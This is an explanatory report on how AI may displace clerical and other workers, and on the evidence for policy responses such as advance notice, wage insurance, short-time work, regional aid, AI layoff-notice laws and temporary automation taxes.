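Briggs expects AI to displace workers unevenly over time. The share of Americans in routine jobs has historically held steady during economic growth and fallen sharply in recessions. Lichtenberg reports that across 25 occupations disrupted by past technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI followed this pattern, it would eliminate about 200,000 more secretarial jobs in a recession that raised unemployment by three percentage points than in normal times.

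The small number of AI layoffs in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that few are coming. The economy was growing for most of the time economists have been looking for them, but it looked less secure by November, when payrolls shrank by 6,000 after forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One bad month doesn't establish a recession, but if one did follow, and half of Goldman's 15 million displacements happened within two years of it, AI would displace 3.75 million people in each of those years, on top of those who lose jobs in an ordinary downturn.

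## Which measures reduce the cost to displaced workers?

Advance notice and wage insurance have the best evidence. Swedish workers with longer notice spent less time without a job. An American wage insurance scheme, which topped up older workers' pay if they took lower-paid jobs, got them back to work about three months sooner and saved the government money. The studies of both measures looked at groups too small to affect other people's chances of finding work, so either measure might achieve less if millions of people lost their jobs at once.

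### Advance notice

The clerical worker in the savings example has enough money to last four months after a layoff, so two months' notice would give them six months to find a new job.

Swedish law requires one month's notice for staff with less than two years' service, rising to six months after ten years. Many white-collar agreements add another six months for people over 55 with long service. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compares workers given notice just before they turned 55 with those given notice just after.

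The younger group received 6.7 months' notice, and the older group received 2.6 months more. The older group stayed with the old employer about 1.3 months longer and spent about a month less out of work, so both groups started their next jobs at about the same time. The average pay cut in the new job was about 9% for the younger group and about 6% for the older group. The wage difference between the groups had disappeared after two years.

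Swedish employers can also pay a worker to accept shorter notice, which allowed Cederlöf and colleagues to compare notice with severance. An extra month of notice cut time out of work by 0.6 months and raised the wage in the next job by 1.7%. Severance worth about a month's pay lengthened time out of work by 1.5 months and did not change the wage in the next job. Notice probably helps more because people search more effectively while they still have a job.

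Longer notice costs employers money because a worker on notice produces about a third less, and some firms keep people longer than they need them. The estimated gain from the longer notice is 1.2 months' earnings per worker, or about 0.3 months after subtracting these costs. For someone earning $42,000 a year, that net gain is roughly $1,000. This is a small gain, and the estimate leaves out any vacancies that workers on notice took from other job seekers. It also concerns people in their fifties who already had long notice. The first two months of notice might be worth more to an American who would otherwise get none.

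The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires only 60 days' notice from employers with at least 100 full-time staff. It applies when closing a site eliminates at least 50 jobs. It also applies when a layoff at one site affects at least 500 people, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. Employers can give less notice after a natural disaster or a sudden change in business they could not have foreseen. A failing company trying to raise money can also delay notice of a closure.

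Much job loss from automation would fall outside these rules. The hypothetical bank that cuts 100 of its 500 tellers would not have to give notice even if all 500 worked in one building, because 100 is only a fifth of the staff. A firm that dismisses 40 people every six months could also avoid the law.

### Short-time work

Under short-time work, an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and workers receive a matching share of unemployment benefit. Bahn and Sanchez Cumming recommend wider use of the American version, which helps employers and workers get through a temporary drop in business.

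Suppose a company with 100 clerical workers, each earning $3,500 a month, has 20% less work for them:

| | Lay off 20 people | Cut everyone's hours by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income of those affected | Falls from $3,500 to $1,750 | Falls from $3,500 to $3,150 |
| Number affected | 20 | 100 |
| Monthly cost of benefits | $35,000 | $35,000 |

The public cost is the same, but nobody loses half her income, and the company still has its trained staff if business recovers. But if software has taken over a fifth of the work, the company will still have 20 people too many when the payments stop.

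Giupponi and Landais studied Italy's short-time work subsidy during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. They found that it kept more people on firms' payrolls, but only while it lasted, and that it held back employment at other local firms, which were often more productive. A permanent subsidy for a shrinking occupation could have the same effect on other firms, and could encourage workers to stay in that occupation too long.

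Short-time work could still reduce layoffs by giving employers time to shrink their workforce through attrition. If a tenth of the 100 workers leave each year, the rate among bank tellers, a year of shorter hours would cut layoffs from 20 to 10.

### Job security councils

Workers in Sweden can get help finding their next job as soon as they receive notice. Employers' associations and unions jointly run job security councils, which offer dismissed workers a personal adviser, help with applications and sometimes a short course. Employers fund the councils through a levy of roughly 0.3% of payroll, whether or not they are laying anyone off. An employer would pay about $126 a year for a clerical worker earning $42,000.

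According to the OECD's *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015), about 85% of displaced Swedes found work again within a year, one of the best records among rich countries. The councils may account for little of this, since Sweden also has long notice periods. In a 2017 study of blue-collar workers, Josefine Andersson, an economist at Uppsala University, tried to isolate the councils' effect by comparing people who had just enough service to qualify for help with people who had slightly too little. The help did not clearly shorten unemployment or raise income, although the next job lasted longer.

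Those workers had been in their jobs for only about a year, so they had less to lose and may have needed less help than a clerk with 20 years in one office. One-to-one help raised earnings in the American job-centre experiment, so early advice seems worth its modest price. But it probably can't explain why displaced Swedes do so well. The councils also leave out many people not covered by the collective agreements, such as the self-employed.

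### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, included wage insurance until the programme ended in 2022. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied the version introduced in 2009.

Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, and it could pay no more than $50,000 a year. The scheme covered half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Someone who had earned $50,000 and found a new job straight away would have received:

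| Pay in the new job | First-year payment | First-year income | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $46,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $4,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

In the last case the worker reaches the limit after one year, so the scheme protected people less well against very large pay cuts. Taking longer to find work could also reduce the total, because the two-year payment period began when unemployment benefit ran out, even if the worker was still out of work. If her benefit stopped after six months and she took the $40,000 job after a year, she would get 18 months of payments, or $7,500.

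Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working and could hide the programme's effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the change at 50 among workers whose layoffs had failed to qualify for the programme.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. After four years, workers just too young to qualify had caught up. By then, eligible workers had earned a total of about $18,000 more, excluding the payments, than the younger workers, who had earned about $69,000. About two-thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work.

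Eligible workers' new jobs paid about as much as those of ineligible workers, even though a subsidy for low-paid jobs could push people into worse ones. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so eligible workers' quicker return to work may have made up for any greater willingness to accept low pay. The scheme did not make people more likely to change industry or move to another county, although its supporters had hoped it would.

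The program appears to have more than paid for itself. The researchers estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and saved the government about $10,800. Slightly more than half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which lasted unusually long for these workers. Most Americans' benefits stop after six months, so getting them back to work a year after a layoff would save nothing on benefits. Even so, the extra income tax alone would have covered the program's cost.

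A scheme's eligibility rules seem to matter a lot. In Canada, a trial that covered 75% of the gap between workers' old and new pay had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Over 40% of eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. Few people joined a German scheme that made them apply before starting a new job.

Unlike this scheme, a national one covering nearly every displaced worker might lead employers to offer lower pay, expecting the government to make up half the difference between a worker's old and new wages. Employers in this scheme didn't know which applicants were eligible, and fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were. At $3,100 a person, covering all of the roughly 2.5 million Americans displaced each year would cost about $7.8 billion before any savings.

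Limiting a scheme to workers displaced by AI would also require someone to decide which job losses AI caused. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators had to use a good deal of judgement to separate job losses caused by trade from those caused by automation. Covering anyone displaced from an established job would be simpler.

### Helping places, or helping people leave them

Support for individual workers misses the waiters and shop staff who lose their jobs because a nearby factory has closed. Aid to the whole area can reach them, as well as people who can't or won't move.

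Regional subsidies can create jobs. Criscuolo, Martin and co-authors (2019) studied British grants for investment in poorer areas, using changes in the rules on which places qualified. Raising the maximum grant by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. Only small firms added jobs, while large firms took the money without expanding.

Bartik (2020) estimates that creating a job costs roughly $200,000 through American business tax incentives, which often go to firms that would have invested anyway. The estimate for services such as advice and tailored training for local manufacturers is roughly $35,000 per job.

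The main objection to regional aid is that the new jobs may go to people other than the displaced workers, as they did in the areas hit by Chinese imports. Regional aid also suits workplace closures better than the loss of clerical jobs to AI, which would be spread fairly evenly across the country.

Relocation grants pay unemployed people to move to where the jobs are. Germany has offered them widely, and Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt (2022) compared neighbouring districts whose job centres promoted the grants to different degrees. Where job centres promoted them more, people applied for more distant jobs and were more likely to take one. But they also searched less near home, and on average they ended up with less work and lower earnings. The grants may still help someone who already has an offer elsewhere.

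For many American homeowners, moving expenses are a small part of the cost of relocating. A grant of a few thousand dollars would not cover the shortfall for someone who owes $10,000 more than their house is worth, or make up for losing a low-interest mortgage that saves them $5,000 a year.

### What governments have done about AI job loss

Three American states have changed their rules on layoff notices because of AI. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that New York began asking employers in 2025 whether AI was a reason for their layoffs, and that Connecticut introduced a similar requirement in October 2026. California passed the most detailed law, SB 951, in September.

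California already required 60 days' notice when a workplace with at least 75 staff laid off 50 or more people within 30 days. Under SB 951, if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must also list the occupations affected, the tasks that machines will take over and the type of system involved. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces the text in *SB 951* (2026). An earlier draft would have given workers 90 days' notice, covered smaller layoffs, and required employers to report when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. On hiring, the final law only orders a study, due by January 2028.

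The law therefore improves information but gives workers no extra time or money. It would cover the bank's 100 tellers if they worked in one building, but not if they worked in branches of 13. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) estimates that an earlier draft would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year afterwards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

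New York's experience suggests that even the information may be poor. In the first year, no employer there cited AI in a layoff notice. Yet employers nationwide cited AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures quoted by Giella. Companies may be more willing to cite AI in a public announcement than on an official form.

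The main federal measures were still proposals in early December 2026:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senators Mark Warner (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | Make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Senator Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Set up a trust fund, paid for by the AI industry, for training and a stronger safety net |
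| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats | Set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and pay for longer in downturns |

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills focus on training, which has a mixed record. Wyden's bill would do more for people with little savings. It would allow up to 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

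As with the existing extensions, job losses in a few occupations might not trigger the extra weeks. If half of the 6.1 million Americans in the most vulnerable jobs became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than two percentage points, so a rate that started at 4.5% would not reach 8.5%.

The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps to pay for displaced workers to get advice, retrain or start a business. The fund predates the current concern about AI, but since 2021 it has explicitly covered workers who lose their jobs to automation, usually when at least 200 people are affected.

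### Which measures would survive a large wave

In the earlier example, 300 clerical workers lose their jobs in a town where employers hire 25 a month, so placing them all takes a year. Advice and wage insurance may help one worker find a job sooner, but unless employers create more vacancies, someone else then waits longer, as happened in the French experiment with job-search help.

Notice would still help because employers would pay for part of the wait. If its length varied with service, as in Sweden, it would also spread out the departures. The table assumes that vacancies go first to people who have already left:

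| Notice | Total time without pay, for all 300 workers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,800 months |
| 60 days for everyone | 1,250 months |
| Staggered, so that 50 people leave each month for six months | 900 months |

The total wait for a new job is no shorter, and a company close to bankruptcy might be unable to pay its share. The Swedish study left out bankruptcies because the collective agreements do not apply to them.

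Unemployment benefits become more valuable in a wave of job losses, because people need them for longer. Wage insurance would still soften the fall in pay, but it would cost more because more people would claim it and new jobs would pay less. Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance worked about as well in places with high unemployment as elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if most people competing for a job had the same insurance.

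Relocation grants would be much less useful if the same occupation shrank everywhere. Regional aid and other support for hiring could add vacancies, but probably not quickly. If the job losses came during a recession, short-time work could protect jobs that would be needed again afterwards, but these would be hard to distinguish from jobs that employers were using the recession to automate.

Any programme would also need to grow very quickly to serve the 1.5 million people a year in Goldman's forecast. Trade Adjustment Assistance served around 200,000 people a year at its busiest, in 2010 and 2011, and never spent more than $1 billion in a year. Its annual cost per person ranged from under $5,000 in those years to about $21,000 in 2021. At those rates, serving 1.5 million people could cost about $7 billion to $31 billion a year.

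Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, suggests designing a similar programme in advance for workers displaced by automation. The programme could expand as data showed more of them losing their jobs. He also recommends that the government publish quarterly figures on moves between occupations. Without them, a wave of clerical layoffs could be well under way before the programme began to expand.

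## Would slowing automation down make people better off?

A modest, temporary tax on automation could help workers in shrinking occupations more than it hurts everyone else, according to two economic models of the United States. The overall gains are small and depend on the government being unable to pay those workers directly. Slowing technical progress itself looks worse than a tax, because it protects workers in much the same way but wastes more resources and raises no money.

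### Workers who cannot borrow

Displaced workers' pay often recovers in part, but banks rarely let them borrow against those future earnings. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms therefore automate too fast, even by a standard that ignores inequality.

Slower automation can work like a loan that no bank would give a worker. Suppose it would give a clerk $1,000 more this year but $1,300 less in four years, while other people would lose the $1,000 now and gain the $1,300 later. If those people could earn 5% a year on their money, $1,000 would grow to only $1,216, so they come out ahead. The clerk also comes out ahead, because she has no savings and would otherwise borrow the $1,000 on a credit card at 20% and owe $2,074 after four years.

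Firms have no reason to slow automation down themselves. A firm compares the price of a machine with the wages it will save, discounting later savings at the market interest rate. It ignores that automation cuts workers' pay just when they are shortest of cash. Economists usually treat such changes in pay as transfers, but here the timing makes the workers' loss larger than the other side's gain.

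In the model, a tax alone leaves some people worse off. To make everyone better off, the government also has to discourage some workers from moving into other occupations, which keeps pay in those occupations higher.

Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to the fall in relative pay for routine jobs that Cortes measured. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its eventual level. The best tax on automation investment starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and disappears by about year 25. It stretches the 16 years to 22. The table shows the effect on each group's welfare, measured as an equivalent change in spending for life:

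| | Change in welfare | For someone who spends $40,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who start in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$320 a year |
| Other existing workers | −0.19% | −$76 a year |
| New generations | −0.08% | −$32 a year |
| Overall | +0.20% | +$80 a year |

The tax closes more than half of the welfare gap that automation opens between the two groups of existing workers. The overall gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when the researchers change assumptions such as how much people have saved. But Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper had put the gain at 4%, 20 times as much, so larger changes to the model can greatly alter the estimate.

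The case for slowing AI could be stronger if AI widens the pay gap quickly, because the gains from slowing automation were larger in experiments where the gap opened faster than it did in the American data. It could be weaker because, as Beraja and Zorzi point out in a 2023 draft, AI for processing language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. The secretaries and office clerks most vulnerable to AI are an exception.

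### Disrupted jobs and a temporary tax

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, divide the economy into "islands", each representing a kind of job. A new technology arrives that can do the work on some of these islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Workers there keep their jobs only by accepting what the machine would cost:

pay = cost of the machine × (1 + tax rate)

If a machine can do a clerk's work for $35,000 a year, the clerk earns $35,000. An 8% tax on the machine raises her pay to $37,800.

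Workers leave disrupted islands at a constant rate, which the researchers inferred from pay and put at 2.7% a year for routine jobs. By 2007, people who had held routine jobs in 1985 had suffered about 70% of the fall in routine pay, which suggests that few had moved to other work. At 2.7% a year, 76% of workers would remain after ten years and 58% after 20, before counting retirements.

Leaving out the effect on other workers' pay, the best tax rate in the model is

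The formula multiplies the ratio of disrupted workers' pay to spending on machines by the extra value of a dollar to those workers and by the percentage fall in their pay for each 1% rise in machine use.

In an invented example, disrupted workers earn $100 billion and firms spend $50 billion on the machines, a ratio of 2. A dollar is worth 20% more to these workers than to the average person, and each 1% rise in machine use lowers their pay by 0.2%. The best tax on the machines is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8%. Years later, the remaining workers earn $50 billion and firms spend $200 billion on machines, so the best tax falls to 1%. The tax should therefore shrink as workers leave.

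Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best tax on automating routine jobs in the United States would have been 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995. It would then have declined, reaching 1% by 2020 in the version with the fastest phase-out. Without a tax, automation left workers in disrupted jobs 1–3% worse off and other workers 8% better off. The tax would have left the disrupted workers better off by 2–4 percentage points and reduced the other workers' gain by 1–2 points.

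If workers can save, the best policy is to hold automation back entirely for the first four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and promising to introduce it gradually six years later, which works like a very long notice period.

Propping up pay in a declining trade also gives people a reason to stay, as many hand-loom weavers did. When the researchers allowed for this, the best tax on automation ended sooner. In some versions, the government should have been subsidising automation by 2020 to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

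Other economists justify robot taxes as a way to redistribute income, even if this reduces total output. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, favour a tax that falls to zero once the affected workers have retired. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, focus on permanent inequality, so their reasoning can support a permanent tax. A tax on machines mainly helps people who compete with machines, whereas an income tax cannot distinguish someone whose pay fell because of a machine from someone who chose to work less.

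### Why slower technical progress is different

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology behind routine automation had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation. A tax and slower progress both make machines more expensive and raise disrupted workers' pay, but with a tax, the extra money that firms spend goes to the government as revenue.

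If firms use 100 machines that cost $30,000 a year each, a 5% tax would raise the cost of each to $31,500. Firms would give up four machines that were saving them less than $1,500 each, or $750 on average. They would pay $144,000 in tax on the other 96.

| | 5% tax | Machines cost 5% more to make |
|---|---|---|
| Savings lost on the four machines | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra spending on the other 96 | $144,000 | $144,000 |
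| Amount the government can give back to households | $144,000 | None |
| Net loss to society | $3,000 | $147,000 |

The net loss excludes the benefit to workers, which is the same in both columns. A small tax discourages only the machines that were barely worth using, while slower progress makes every machine use more labour and materials than it otherwise would.

By this reasoning, a pause in developing new AI models would be an expensive way to protect jobs, although it might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as safety. But in the model, slower progress can help if automation is untaxed, workers are slow to move to other work, and the biggest advances come early. AI might fit those conditions better than the automation of routine jobs did.

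Both models also leave out one of the main costs of sudden job loss. In both, workers find new jobs at the same rate however many others are looking, so a wave of layoffs does not create a queue for jobs. In Levy Yeyati's model, which includes a queue, the faster automation path needs a productivity gain of 7.2% to break even in welfare. Slowing a sudden wave could therefore bring larger gains than Beraja and Zorzi or Lehr and Restrepo estimate.

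### Do firms destroy the demand they depend on?

A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but its competitors bear part of the loss when that worker has less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that this leads firms to automate so much that both workers and owners end up worse off.

If AI can do a $40,000 job for $12,000, the firm saves $28,000 before the cost of fitting the AI into its operations. If the worker recovers 30% of her pay from a new job or benefits, she loses $28,000. If she would have spent half of that on the industry's products, the industry loses $14,000 in sales. In an industry of seven equal firms, the firm that automated loses only $2,000 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $12,000.

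Some tasks are harder to hand over to AI than others. Each of the seven firms will keep automating until integrating the next task costs $26,000, but together they lose money on every task that costs more than $14,000 to integrate, so they automate almost twice as much as would be best for them collectively. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A tax of $12,000 per automated job would remove the problem, but a tax on profits would not, because the choice that maximises profit before tax also maximises profit after tax.

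The argument depends on displaced workers losing income that nobody replaces. If they recovered all of it, the problem would disappear, and if they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The 30% recovery in the example is an illustration from the paper, not an estimate. Judging by the lasting earnings losses that follow mass layoffs, a recovery of about 80% is more realistic once people are back at work. The loss to rivals would then be about $3,400 instead of $12,000.

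How owners use the savings also matters. The basic version of the model assumes they spend none of the savings in the industry. If workers recover 80% of their income, owners would have to spend only 14% of the savings there to make up for the lost sales. Also, few workers spend half their pay on their own industry's products; a bank clerk, for example, spends very little on banking.

Another weakness is that the calculated losses leave out what customers gain from lower prices, although firms in the model sell as much as before at those prices. The danger would be greatest if many industries laid people off at once and few of those workers found other jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign would be profits falling alongside mass layoffs, and they acknowledge that displacement has not been large or fast enough for this pattern to appear.

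### The cost of waiting

Slowing automation delays cheaper goods and better services, and some of the people this hurts have not yet entered the workforce. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, new generations lose little from a slowdown, but the model is based on machines that raised productivity only slightly. If AI led to much better medical treatment, for example, a delay could harm patients far more than it helped displaced workers.

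Past automation may have been less valuable than it looked. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that inefficient automation offset 60–90% of automation's productivity gains in the United States between 1980 and 2016. Firms have a strong reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Eliminating that extra pay raises profits but does not itself increase output. If AI follows the same pattern, delaying automation would cost society less than the savings firms would forgo.

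A temporary tax might also be hard to end, because companies and workers who benefit would lobby to keep it. When Colombia opened to imports in 1990, its government planned to cut tariffs gradually but rushed the change, partly because it feared that opponents would block the later cuts. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have left a quarter of the original protection in place ten years later. The rapid cuts would have made sense only if workers had been leaving the affected industries at about 20% a year, not the estimated 3%.

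### What would the government tax?

A tax on automation is easiest to collect when the machine is easy to identify. Beraja and Zorzi cite Nevada, which taxes transport companies that use self-driving vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva, where a proposal would have taxed shops that install automated checkouts. Software is harder to tax because the same product can replace workers or help them do more. For example, an accountant may use an AI model to serve more clients while her former employer uses the same model to replace her.

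*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that include taxes on data centres, chips, AI companies' revenue and employers who automate. Another is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Token use would be fairly simple to measure, but the tax would charge the accountant and her former employer at the same rate, and it would miss robots that use little text.

The ideal tax in Lehr and Restrepo's model varies by occupation. In the version with the lowest taxes, the 1996 rate would have been 4.5% on technology that replaced clerks and 6.1% on technology that replaced production workers. No government could set such rates reliably while an occupation was still changing. A single rate would be more practical, though it would slow some useful technology that displaces nobody.

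Removing tax advantages for machines avoids part of the problem. Beraja and Zorzi note that American taxes seem to favour automation, and that their results may support cutting these subsidies rather than adding a new tax. South Korea took this approach when it reduced tax credits for investment in automation. In Pringle (2026), *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, the Microsoft co-founder makes a similar complaint about the tax system and supports taxing both robots and AI tokens.

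An American bill from September 2026 would tax AI tokens mainly to pay for new jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Raising money and slowing automation partly conflict, since a tax that discourages firms from using AI collects less. Both models favour taxing automation early, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before acting would miss much of the benefit.

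### Work moving abroad

If one country taxes automation, its firms may move work to countries without the tax, or lose customers to foreign competitors with lower costs. Workers would then lose their jobs anyway, and the country would also lose the savings from automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a charge on imports, like the charges some governments put on imports based on their carbon emissions.

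A hospital cannot easily move its reception desk abroad, but an insurer can send claims processing to another country or buy AI services that run there. Office work is more exposed to AI than most manual work, and the option to relocate it also makes it harder to protect with a national tax. Neither Beraja and Zorzi nor Lehr and Restrepo include such relocation in their estimates for automation, so they probably overstate what one country could achieve alone.

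### Paying displaced workers instead

Lehr and Restrepo find that a government would have no reason to tax automation if it could identify the workers whom automation harms and pay them directly. The payments would protect those workers without discouraging firms from using better machines.

Such payments could be expensive. To match the benefit of the tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government would have to give the average worker in an automated occupation about $19,000 over the whole transition, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total. That total covers everyone who starts out in routine work, which was more than half of all jobs in 1980, and most of those people would not be laid off. Paying only those who lost their jobs would cost much less, but it would give nothing to workers who kept their jobs but whose pay fell.

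It is also difficult to direct aid to the workers who lose income. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of pay that workers lost to import competition, Trade Adjustment Assistance payments rose by less than one cent, and all government transfers together offset about ten cents. General income support reaches more people, but in the model it also leads workers who have lost nothing to work less, so the best response to automation increases such support only slightly.

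Wage insurance for anyone displaced from an established job may avoid much of this trade-off. It would not cover graduates whom firms never hire, but a tax on automation may not help them either, since it leaves new generations slightly worse off in Beraja and Zorzi's model.
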